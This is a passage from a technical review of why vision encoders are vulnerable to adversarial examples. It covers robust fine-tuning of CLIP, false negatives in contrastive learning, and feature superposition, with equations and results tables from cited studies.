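With both methods, accuracy on clean images falls as the training budget grows. But LORE is better than FARE in every column, so part of FARE's loss was unnecessary. The difference is larger for DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions. With a training budget of 8 levels, a small DINOv2 encoder classified 55.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly after FARE and 75.1% after LORE, and the LORE version was also more robust at every attack size tested. The accuracy lost with any one method is therefore at most an upper limit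 on how much the fragile patterns contributed to accuracy.

Papers from 2026 still treat the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as unsolved. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls balancing the two a key focus of research, and tries to improve the balance by generating attacks with richer text descriptions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images and their captions. Its best version averaged 38.39% accuracy at one attack strength and 55.84% on clean images. Among the methods the paper compares, FARE, which uses neither labels nor captions, kept the highest clean accuracy.

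Fine-tuning also seems to affect more than the directions that attackers use. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP encoders much less sensitive to random noise. A fine-tuned encoder could lose useful fine detail along with the fragile patterns, or become less able to separate similar pictures.

What the training removes is easier to see in text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) made CLIP's text encoder robust to changes of a single character. Such a change can turn one word into another, so a single character can be both fragile and useful. When the training attacks were free to create new words, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, because the classification relies on the encoded class names. When the attacks could not create new English words, accuracy fell much less,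 and the encoder still became more robust. In this case, the loss of accuracy depended on whether the encoder had to ignore differences that carry meaning.

### Keeping a second encoder for clean images

Defences for other pre-trained encoders also reduce accuracy on clean images. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an earlier method, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

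One defence avoids losing accuracy on clean images by using three encoders. Two are adversarially fine-tuned public encoders, and the third learns only from the user's own clean images. Each has its own classifier, and the system relies on the classifiers that are most confident about a given picture. With public encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the defence had an average accuracy of 93.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.3% for the undefended baseline. On clean photographs of house numbers, it raised average accuracy from the baseline's 66.4% to 94.6%.

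The rise on house numbers probably comes from the third encoder, which learned from house numbers directly, while the public ones had learned from CIFAR-10. The rise is too large to be an effect of robustness. The attacks in these tests also target the public encoders, and an attacker who knew about all three could target the unprotected one too. The defence keeps its accuracy on clean images by leaving one encoder free to use fragile patterns, so it does not show that a single encoder can become robust without losing accuracy.

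## How contrastive training spreads classes apart

A classifier built on an encoder can also be fragile because training leaves images of different classes close together. If pictures of cats and dogs have nearby representations, a small shift in a representation is enough to make the classifier confuse them. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that contrastive learning has this effect because, without labels, it pushes any two different pictures apart, even if both show cats.

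### Alignment and uniformity

Contrastive methods usually scale every representation to length 1, so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere. For two views $v$ and $v^+$ of one image and views $v_1^-,\dots,v_M^-$ of $M$ other images, the *negatives*, the contrastive loss given earlier becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_M = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(v)^\top f(v^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(v)^\top f(v^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(v)^\top f(v_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

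As $M$ grows, the sum in the denominator approaches $M$ times its average, and the matching view's own term becomes negligible. Subtracting $\log M$, which does not depend on the encoder, leaves two terms, as Wang and Isola (2020) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*:

$$\mathcal{L}_M - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(v)^\top f(v^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[e^{f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau}\big]\Big].$$

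The first term measures *alignment* and is lowest when two views of an image always have the same representation. The second term, where $x$ and $x'$ are drawn independently from the data, measures *uniformity* and is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly. Pairs with nearby representations raise it steeply because of the exponential.

No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite collection of images, because perfect alignment maps each image to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Still, contrastive training spreads images out in practice. Wang and Isola compared encoders on CIFAR-10 with only two outputs, so that the representations lay on a circle. The contrastive encoder spread the images more evenly than a supervised or an untrained one.

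### From missing labels to a fragile classifier

A *false negative pair* consists of two images of the same class that contrastive training pushes apart. The argument of Gupta and colleagues has three steps:

1. False negative pairs make individual images, rather than whole classes, spread evenly over the sphere.
2. An even spread of images separates the classes only weakly, as measured by the average distance between images of different classes divided by the average distance within a class.
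3. Weak separation leaves images close to the borders between classes, where a small change can push them across.

The comparison here is with *supervised contrastive learning*, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push apart only images of different classes. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the supervised contrastive loss is lowest when the representations of each class shrink to a single point and these points form a regular simplex, with all points equally far apart. The same arrangement is ideal for ordinary classification training if the representations have limited length. Both proofs assume balanced classes, enough dimensions, and an encoder that can place images anywhere.

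At the opposite extreme, every class covers the whole sphere evenly, so no classifier could tell the classes apart. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) describes this case as class-uniform. Contrastive encoders lie somewhere between the two extremes.

### Do false negatives cause the spread?

The first step has good theoretical support. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) studies a contrastive loss that leaves images of the same class out of the denominator but does nothing to pull them together. It proves that this loss is also lowest when each class collapses to one corner of a simplex. In the ideal case, removing these false negatives is therefore enough to replace an even spread of images with an even spread of classes.

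With 100 labelled examples per class, a linear probe on CIFAR-10 reached 86.3% accuracy after ordinary contrastive training and 95.6% after training without false negatives. The classes also formed tighter clusters when false negatives were removed.

In practice, the spread is only roughly even. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that training with small batches pushes negative pairs too far apart, and that penalising the variance of their similarities reduces this effect.

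### Does an even spread bring the classes closer?

For the second step, Gupta and colleagues divide the surface area $A$ of the sphere equally among $C$ classes, so each class gets an area of $A/C$. They assume that the distance from a class's centre to its border is proportional to this area. In supervised training, the distance between images of one class shrinks towards zero, so the ratio of between-class to within-class distance grows without limit. They argue that images of one class must stay at least $A/N$ apart in contrastive training, where $N$ is the number of images, so the ratio stays finite.

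This argument treats areas as if they were distances. On a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the width of a small patch grows with the $(d-1)$th root of its area. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a class's patch has 5,000 times the area of a single image's. In 128 dimensions, a common size for the output of contrastive training, the class's patch is only $5000^{1/127} \approx 1.07$ times as wide as the image's. The argument also compares the smallest distance within a class with a ratio defined by average distances.

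If images were spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, most would still lie close to another class, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region is near its edge. Suppose ten classes each occupy a tenth of the sphere in 128 dimensions. The isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far a region's points can lie from its border, implies that the average image is at most about 0.04 from another class's region, while two random images are about 1.41 apart. If each class instead collapsed to its own corner of a simplex, every image would be about 0.75 from the nearest border midway between two corners.

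Real encoders do not have to be this bad, because images do not fill the sphere. The loss also does not determine which images end up next to each other. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that two images can swap places, along with their altered views, without changing the loss. The same even spread could therefore group the cats together or scatter them among the dogs.

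Wang and Liu also varied the evenness by changing the temperature. They measured evenness as $-\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}\big]$, where $t$ is a constant and higher values mean a more even spread. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Temperature | Evenness | Average cosine within a class | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.86 | 0.04 | 79.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 83.3% |
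| 0.7 | 3.17 | 0.33 | 82.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.96 | 0.37 | 82.2% |

At the lowest temperature, the embeddings of two images from the same class were almost at right angles on average, hardly closer than random points on the sphere. Yet a linear probe classified four in five images correctly. Average distance is therefore a poor predictor of whether a probe can separate the classes.

Luthra and colleagues explain why. For a probe, what matters most is the spread along the line joining two class centres, $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$:

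$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\langle f(x)-\mu_i,\, u_{ij}\rangle\big]}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}, \qquad u_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|},$$

with $x$ drawn from class $i$. A class can be wide in a hundred other directions without touching its neighbour. In their experiments, contrastive training reduced $\tilde V$ by about a factor of ten but reduced the total spread within classes only modestly.

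SimCLR and many later methods apply the loss to the output of a small additional network, the projection head. After training, users normally discard the head and attach the probe to the layer below it. Training therefore spreads out the head's outputs on the sphere directly, but it spreads out the probe's inputs only indirectly.

### Does a wide gap protect a classifier?

Gupta and colleagues support the third step by noting that deep classifiers are typically smooth, so an image further from a border should need a larger change to cross it. This holds only if the encoders being compared are equally steep, meaning that their outputs change equally fast as the input changes. Steepness reduces the guaranteed margin, as in Camuto and colleagues' bound for autoencoders, so an encoder with twice the gap and twice the steepness is no safer.

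Adversarial attacks on supervised classifiers can succeed even when the classes are far apart. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the classes had nearly collapsed to the corners of a simplex, about 96° apart. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels out of 255 hardly disturbed this arrangement. But targeted attacks that changed pixels by at most 8 levels succeeded on every training image. They moved the images far past the class border, to cluster in almost the same directions as the centres of the target classes.

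Robustness does not require collapse either. Networks trained with TRADES, a robust training method that balances accuracy on attacked and unattacked inputs, were about ten times less collapsed than adversarially trained ones.

Explanations of adversarial examples in supervised classifiers that rely on margins usually also consider explicitly how quickly the classifier's scores change with the image. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measure the margin between the images themselves. Every CIFAR-10 training image differs from the nearest one of another class by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. They prove that a classifier can always be both accurate and robust on data separated like this, provided its scores change slowly enough around each image. They therefore attribute the lack of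 robustness to current training methods rather than to the data. Gupta and colleagues instead argue that the margin is missing between representations, and they attribute this to the choice of training pairs.

### The controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of the training method, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks in three ways, for 1,000 epochs each. They altered the training images in the same way for all three, except that ordinary supervised training used weaker colour changes. They averaged all results over five runs.

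The ratio of between-class to within-class distance on CIFAR-10 was 1.98 with supervised contrastive training and 1.19 with self-supervised training. The supervised encoder separated the classes better, though it was far from complete collapse, where the ratio would be infinite.

They measured robustness with several attacks, including AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. The table gives accuracy when each pixel value may change by at most one level out of 255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack.

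| Images | Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 13.6% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised, contrastive | 76.3% | 11.9% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-supervised, contrastive | 68.9% | 8.7% | 13% |

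The self-supervised encoder is the weakest on both datasets, as the argument predicts, but class separation cannot be the only thing that changes between these encoders. The two supervised methods have the same ideal arrangement of classes, yet they differ by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, more than the 4.9 points between cross-entropy (the ordinary classification loss) and self-supervised training. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy is the more robust of the two supervised methods under AutoAttack.

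Even the most robust model in the table misclassifies more than three quarters of the images after a change of one grey level per pixel value. So if false negatives explain the differences between the models, they still explain only a small part of the total vulnerability.

### How common are false negatives?

With $C$ balanced classes, two randomly chosen images share a class with probability about $1/C$. That is 1 in 10 for CIFAR-10, 1 in 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1 in 1,000 for ImageNet. In a batch of 1,024 images, each image has about 102 false negatives (negatives from its own class) if there are ten classes, but only about one if there are a thousand.

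If false negatives cause the weakness, it should shrink as the number of classes grows. The CIFAR results partly support this. Under AutoAttack, supervised contrastive training kept 25% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and self-supervised training kept 15%, a gap of about 11 points before rounding. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 3 points. It was also narrower on CIFAR-100 under the other attacks. However, the gap between self-supervised training and cross-entropy did not shrink under AutoAttack. It was just under 5 points on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 6 on CIFAR-100.

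A theorem of Luthra and colleagues makes a similar prediction. Leaving out the false negatives changes the contrastive loss by at most

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

for balanced classes. This is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand, which suggests that false negatives hardly matter on ImageNet.

But the theorem does not include a temperature. With a temperature $\tau$, the same proof gives $e^{2/\tau}$ in place of $e^2$, and at $\tau = 0.2$ the limit for a thousand classes rises from 0.007 to about 3.1, too large to guarantee much. The limit rises because negatives close to the image count for more. Wang and Liu show that the push from each negative is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its cosine similarity to the image, and images of the same class tend to be more similar. If images of the same class had a cosine of 0.5 and all others had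 a cosine of 0, then at $\tau = 0.1$ each false negative would push $e^5 \approx 148$ times as hard as a true one. One false negative per thousand images would then supply about 13% of the total push. The share would be much smaller at higher temperatures or if images of the same class were less similar.

Two losses with similar values can also lead to different encoders, as Luthra and colleagues acknowledge. On mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, probe accuracy was 72.9% for the encoder trained with false negatives and 81.3% for the one trained without them, even though only one negative in a hundred was false. The comparison did not include adversarial attacks.

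For ImageNet, the explanation therefore predicts a smaller disadvantage than on CIFAR-10, but the size of the disadvantage depends on the temperature, how similar images of a class are, and what counts as a class. Images of two terrier breeds are a true negative pair under ImageNet's labels but a false negative pair for a user who only wants to find dogs. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes the same point about the benefits of removing false negatives. Gupta and colleagues did find contrastive ImageNet encoders less robust than supervised ones, but *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) found the opposite.

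### Leaving out suspected false negatives

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from an attempt to remove false negatives, the same-class pairs that training pushes apart. Without labels, one can only guess which pairs these are, and similarity is the obvious clue. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) identifies likely false negatives and either drops them from the loss or treats them as matching views. *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2021) removes more of them as training progresses, using clusters of similar images as provisional classes. Both methods aim to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

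Gupta and colleagues adapted the idea to robustness. Their method stops pushing two images in a batch apart when the similarity of their representations exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99, because early representations are unreliable, and falls to 0.7 during training. The method does not pull similar images closer together, since wrong matches early in training would then reduce robustness.

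| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | One-step attack, 16 levels | AutoAttack, 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| With the method of Huynh and colleagues | 94.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% |
| With the method of Chen and colleagues | 95.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| With a fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| With a threshold falling from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
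| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% |

According to the paper's summary, the method closes up to 68% of the robustness gap between SimCLR and supervised contrastive training. This figure is for the one-step attack with a budget of 16 levels, under which SimCLR loses 86% of its accuracy, the supervised encoder 67% and the new method 73%. The method therefore recovers 13 of the 19 points. Under AutoAttack at one level, a much harder test, the reported share is 58%. That result is still striking, because the method's accuracy of 19.3% is slightly above the 18.6% of ordinary supervised training with cross-entropy.

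The experiment is good evidence that pushing similar images apart makes contrastive encoders more fragile, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The two earlier methods gave higher accuracy on ordinary images, which suggests that they separated the classes at least as well, yet they gained much less robustness. A similarity threshold also removes similar images from different classes and keeps false negatives that look different. A better test would use labels to remove only the false negatives, as Luthra and colleagues did, and then attack the resulting encoders.

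Removing false negatives also improves robustness far less than adversarial training does. With a budget of 8 levels, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the contrastive encoder to 0.0%. RoCL, which trains contrastively on attacked images without labels, reached 40.8%. Also removing suspected false negatives raised this to 43.1%.

### Movement without classes

Every step of the argument after the first refers to classes, so it can explain why a classifier on top of the encoder makes mistakes, but not why a small change to an image moves its representation so far. For tasks that compare individual images, an even spread should, if anything, help, because an attack has to move an image's representation further to bring it close to that of a different image. In a collapsed class, the representations of different images are almost the same to begin with. Yet in tests by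 Petrov and Kwiatkowska, attacked images almost never remained closest to their own originals, whether or not the encoder was trained with labels.

Contrastive training might also increase how far a perturbation moves the representation, by making the encoder steep between images that look alike. Near-duplicates within a class can be much closer in pixel values than images of different classes, so an encoder that pushes them far apart has to be steeper. Separating different classes need not make the encoder steep. If the representation changed at a constant rate between the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes, the usual perturbation budget of 0.031 would cover only about 15% of the distance between them. The method of Gupta and colleagues uses a threshold that starts at 0.99, so it doesn't push apart the pairs whose representations are closest. The method may therefore work partly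 by making the encoder less steep. Measuring the encoder Jacobian with and without the threshold would test this.

This argument is harder to apply to methods without negative pairs. Gupta and colleagues accept that the weakness they describe does not directly affect self-distillation methods such as BYOL, SimSiam and DINO. They do extend the argument to SwAV, which also lacks negative pairs but spreads images out by assigning them to clusters of equal size. Masked autoencoders (MAE) and VAEs do not compare different images during training. Yet Petrov and Kwiatkowska's impersonation attack succeeded nearly as often on SimSiam and MAE as on SimCLR, so the fragility of those two encoders must come from something other than false negatives.

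## Interference between features that share dimensions

Every encoder, whether or not its training pushes different images apart, has a limited number of output dimensions, usually a few hundred to a few thousand. Images can differ in many more ways than that. Some interpretability researchers think this shortage of dimensions is itself a cause of adversarial examples.

### Features as directions

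The argument assumes that a network represents each property of an input, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction in the space of its activations. These properties are the "features" of this theory. For Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, any function that turns an image into a number was a feature. The representation of an input is then a sum over features,

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ is the strength of the feature in the input. A later layer or a linear probe can read feature $j$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$:

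$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is *interference*, the sum of all the other activations, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$.

Features along orthogonal directions don't interfere, because their overlap is zero, but a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. A model can represent more than $d$ features by using directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*. If small overlaps are acceptable, many more features fit, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $d$. In 768 dimensions, a common size for an encoder, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036.

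Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, and an absent feature causes no interference. If every overlap is 0.1 or −0.1 and three other features are present at full strength, the interference is at most 0.3 and typically about 0.17. A network can remove much of this interference by subtracting a constant, such as 0.2, and using a ReLU to set negative results to zero.

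### Fifty small nudges

An attacker can choose combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain. Suppose that the target feature is absent and that 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. Raising each of the 50 by 0.05 adds

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

to the reading of the target, which is enough to get past the threshold of 0.2. If the attacker raised or lowered each feature at random, most of the effects would cancel and the reading would typically change by about 0.035.

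A direct push on the target feature raises its reading more than interference does for a change of the same length. The 50 nudges have a total length of $0.05\sqrt{50} \approx 0.35$, and a direct push of that length would raise the reading by 0.35. But that higher reading would be accurate, because a direct push changes what the input contains, whereas the nudges produce a reading of something that is not there. The most damaging change of this length combines the two and would raise the reading by about 0.43.

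### The first toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed the link to adversarial examples after studying superposition in a very small autoencoder. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and each number is one feature. The encoder and decoder share a weight matrix $W$:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $W^\top W$ contains all the overlaps between features. When a model has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the features it stores depend on how often they are absent. If they are always present, the model gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all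 five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

The row of $W^\top W$ for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$ without superposition and something like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$ with it, and every $\epsilon$ gives an attacker another input to use. Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable their models were to input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed no gradient back, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from $W^\top W$ and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of *features per dimension*, $\|W\|_F^2/m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. The numerator approximates the number of stored features because a stored feature has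 a column of length about 1 in $W$ and an ignored one has a column of length about 0.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, but they noted that even unlimited training data might not remove this vulnerability, because superposition would still be the best solution. If encoders were fragile only because training leaves them unconstrained between examples, more data would fill at least some of the gaps.

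### Controlling superposition in an autoencoder

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment to 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on inputs whose sparsity ranged from every feature always present to each present 10% of the time. Their attack added a little noise to avoid the problem with gradients, then took one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error.

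As features became rarer, the models stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped only when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is −1. Raising one feature in a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets that negative value to zero.

Changing the sparsity changes both the inputs and the amount of superposition, so this experiment alone cannot separate their effects. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, since fewer ReLUs are active, and that the true effect of superposition may therefore be larger than it looks. Adversarial training is a better check because it can change superposition while the original data stay the same. New models trained on equal parts clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per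 dimension at a given sparsity and were less vulnerable. Many were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of autoencoder to test which features adversarial training removes. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong (values scaled up by a factor of 6) and 70 were weak (values scaled down to at most 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

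Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the result may depend mainly on the sizes chosen for the attack and the weak features. The attack was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1 for the sparsest inputs, which is nearly five times the largest value of a weak feature. An attack of that size can completely overwrite any weak feature, so an autoencoder that has to restore the original input does better if it ignores those features.

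### Changing a representation without classes

These autoencoders learn only to reconstruct their inputs, so they have no class labels or boundaries between classes. Superposition can therefore make a model vulnerable without either. The experiments attacked the decoder's output, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on the encoder's representation.

Suppose that all 100 directions have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, so that $WW^\top = 5I$. An input contains feature $b$ at strength 1 and nothing else. The attacker wants to give it the representation of an input that contains only feature $a$, whose direction is orthogonal to that of $b$. The shortest change that does this is

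$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{5}\,W^\top (v_a - v_b), \qquad \text{since} \quad W\delta = v_a - v_b.$$

This change raises $a$ from 0 to 0.2, lowers $b$ from 1 to 0.8, and shifts the other 98 features by about 0.06 each, some to slightly below zero. The altered input still consists mostly of $b$, but its representation is exactly that of $a$. The change has length 0.63, while fully replacing $b$ with $a$ would take a change of length 1.41.

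A change of 0.63 is still large for an input of length 1. The ratio of the attack's length to the real replacement's length is one over the square root of the number of features per dimension. With 100 features per dimension instead of five, the attack would be a tenth as long as the real replacement.

### Predicting the best attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the corresponding attack for a small classifier. Each input is divided into blocks, one for each class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest total. One matrix, $W_e$, compresses the input into a few dimensions, and a second turns the result into a score $z_c = w_c^\top W_e x$ for each class $c$. They could recalculate the correct label after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if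 the predicted label changed and the correct one did not.

To change the label from $j$ to $k$, the attacker has to raise $z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top W_e x$. For a fixed Euclidean length, the change that raises it most is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

This has the same form as the attack on the autoencoder, with two class directions in place of $v_a$ and $v_b$. Each input value $i$ changes in proportion to $v_i^\top(w_k - w_j)$, so even the inputs of an unrelated class change if their direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions.

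Two models that each represent three classes in two dimensions can have different best attacks, depending on how the classes are arranged. Suppose class 1 points along $(1,0)$ and class 2 along $(0,1)$. If class 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs of class 3. If class 3 points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the best attack strongly lowers them.

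Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the attacks that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for thirty in ten, and 0.92 for ninety in thirty. Random directions had a similarity of zero. A close match is expected in a linear model, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD should find with or without superposition. But the match was about as good when they added a ReLU to the output. Two attacks that use only the model's outputs also partly agreed with the prediction, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest model.

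Removing the superposition is a stronger test. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 as the number of classes per dimension grows.

| Size of the model | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
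| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes attacks easier for a different reason: it brings the highest totals closer together. But this can't explain the whole decline, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

### What superposition adds to the linear explanation

The superposition explanation builds on the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes add up to a large one. In the toy autoencoder, the two explanations are nearly the same. The encoder Jacobian is $W$, and the average of its 20 squared singular values is $\|W\|_F^2/20$, which is the number of features per dimension. The largest singular value is at least the square root of that number, so an encoder that packs in more features must be steeper in some direction.

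Superposition adds a reason why a model's weights would respond to things that people ignore, which Tanay and Griffin showed does not follow from linearity alone. It would produce such weights in any model with too few dimensions to keep its features separate, even if the irrelevant features do not help with the task. Stevinson and colleagues' uncompressed classifier was just as linear as their compressed ones, but it had no adversarial examples.

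The explanation also has a problem, because a single table of overlaps predicts an attack only where the network is nearly linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that image encoders typically stop being nearly linear before the change to the image reaches one grey level. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference instead accumulates from layer to layer, with the spurious features in one layer perturbing the next. This would not require the whole network to be linear.

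Networks with random weights are harder to explain by superposition, because they are vulnerable without having learned any features. An encoder does compress 150,528 pixel values into a few hundred dimensions, but if every pixel value counted as a feature, superposition would mean little more than compression. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

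### When attacks transfer

The best attack depends only on how much the feature directions overlap. If one model's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same, so the best attack is too. Attacks should therefore transfer between models that arrange their features similarly. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this arrangement depends largely on which features tend to occur together in the data.

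Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training their small classifier from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, each model arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between models. When the inputs of certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly every model found the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In the models with six classes and two dimensions, the correlation between different models' overlaps rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three kinds of data.

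This could explain why Pulfer and colleagues found that adversarial examples rarely transfer between self-supervised encoders. Encoders trained on different tasks would represent different features of the same images, and so would probably arrange them differently. Encoders of different sizes trained by the same method should be more alike, and adversarial examples did transfer somewhat more often between them. Comparing the feature directions of those encoders would test this explanation.

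### Squeezing a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same effects in image classifiers. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed towards every class other than the original and the target. They compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between class directions. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". These are the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2 levels out of 255:

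| Width of the layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attacks followed the predicted pattern closely when the layer was narrow, but some of this agreement is built into the measurement. With only two dimensions, any movement that favours the target class over the original lies within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, so its effects on other classes can't differ much from the prediction. With ten dimensions, the features overlap so little that there is little interference to predict.

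The last column is a more serious problem for the theory, because accuracy under attack hardly changed when the average overlap fell by a factor of five. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did fall as the layer narrowed, so Stevinson and colleagues point out that vulnerability to attack is not just a side effect of lower capacity. Overlap between class directions in the last layer affects which other classes an attack disturbs, but the figures also imply that it is not the cause of these networks' fragility. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it.

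Similar patterns can appear without a narrow layer. With stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, a 384-dimensional transformer effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation with the prediction rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Measuring superposition in real networks

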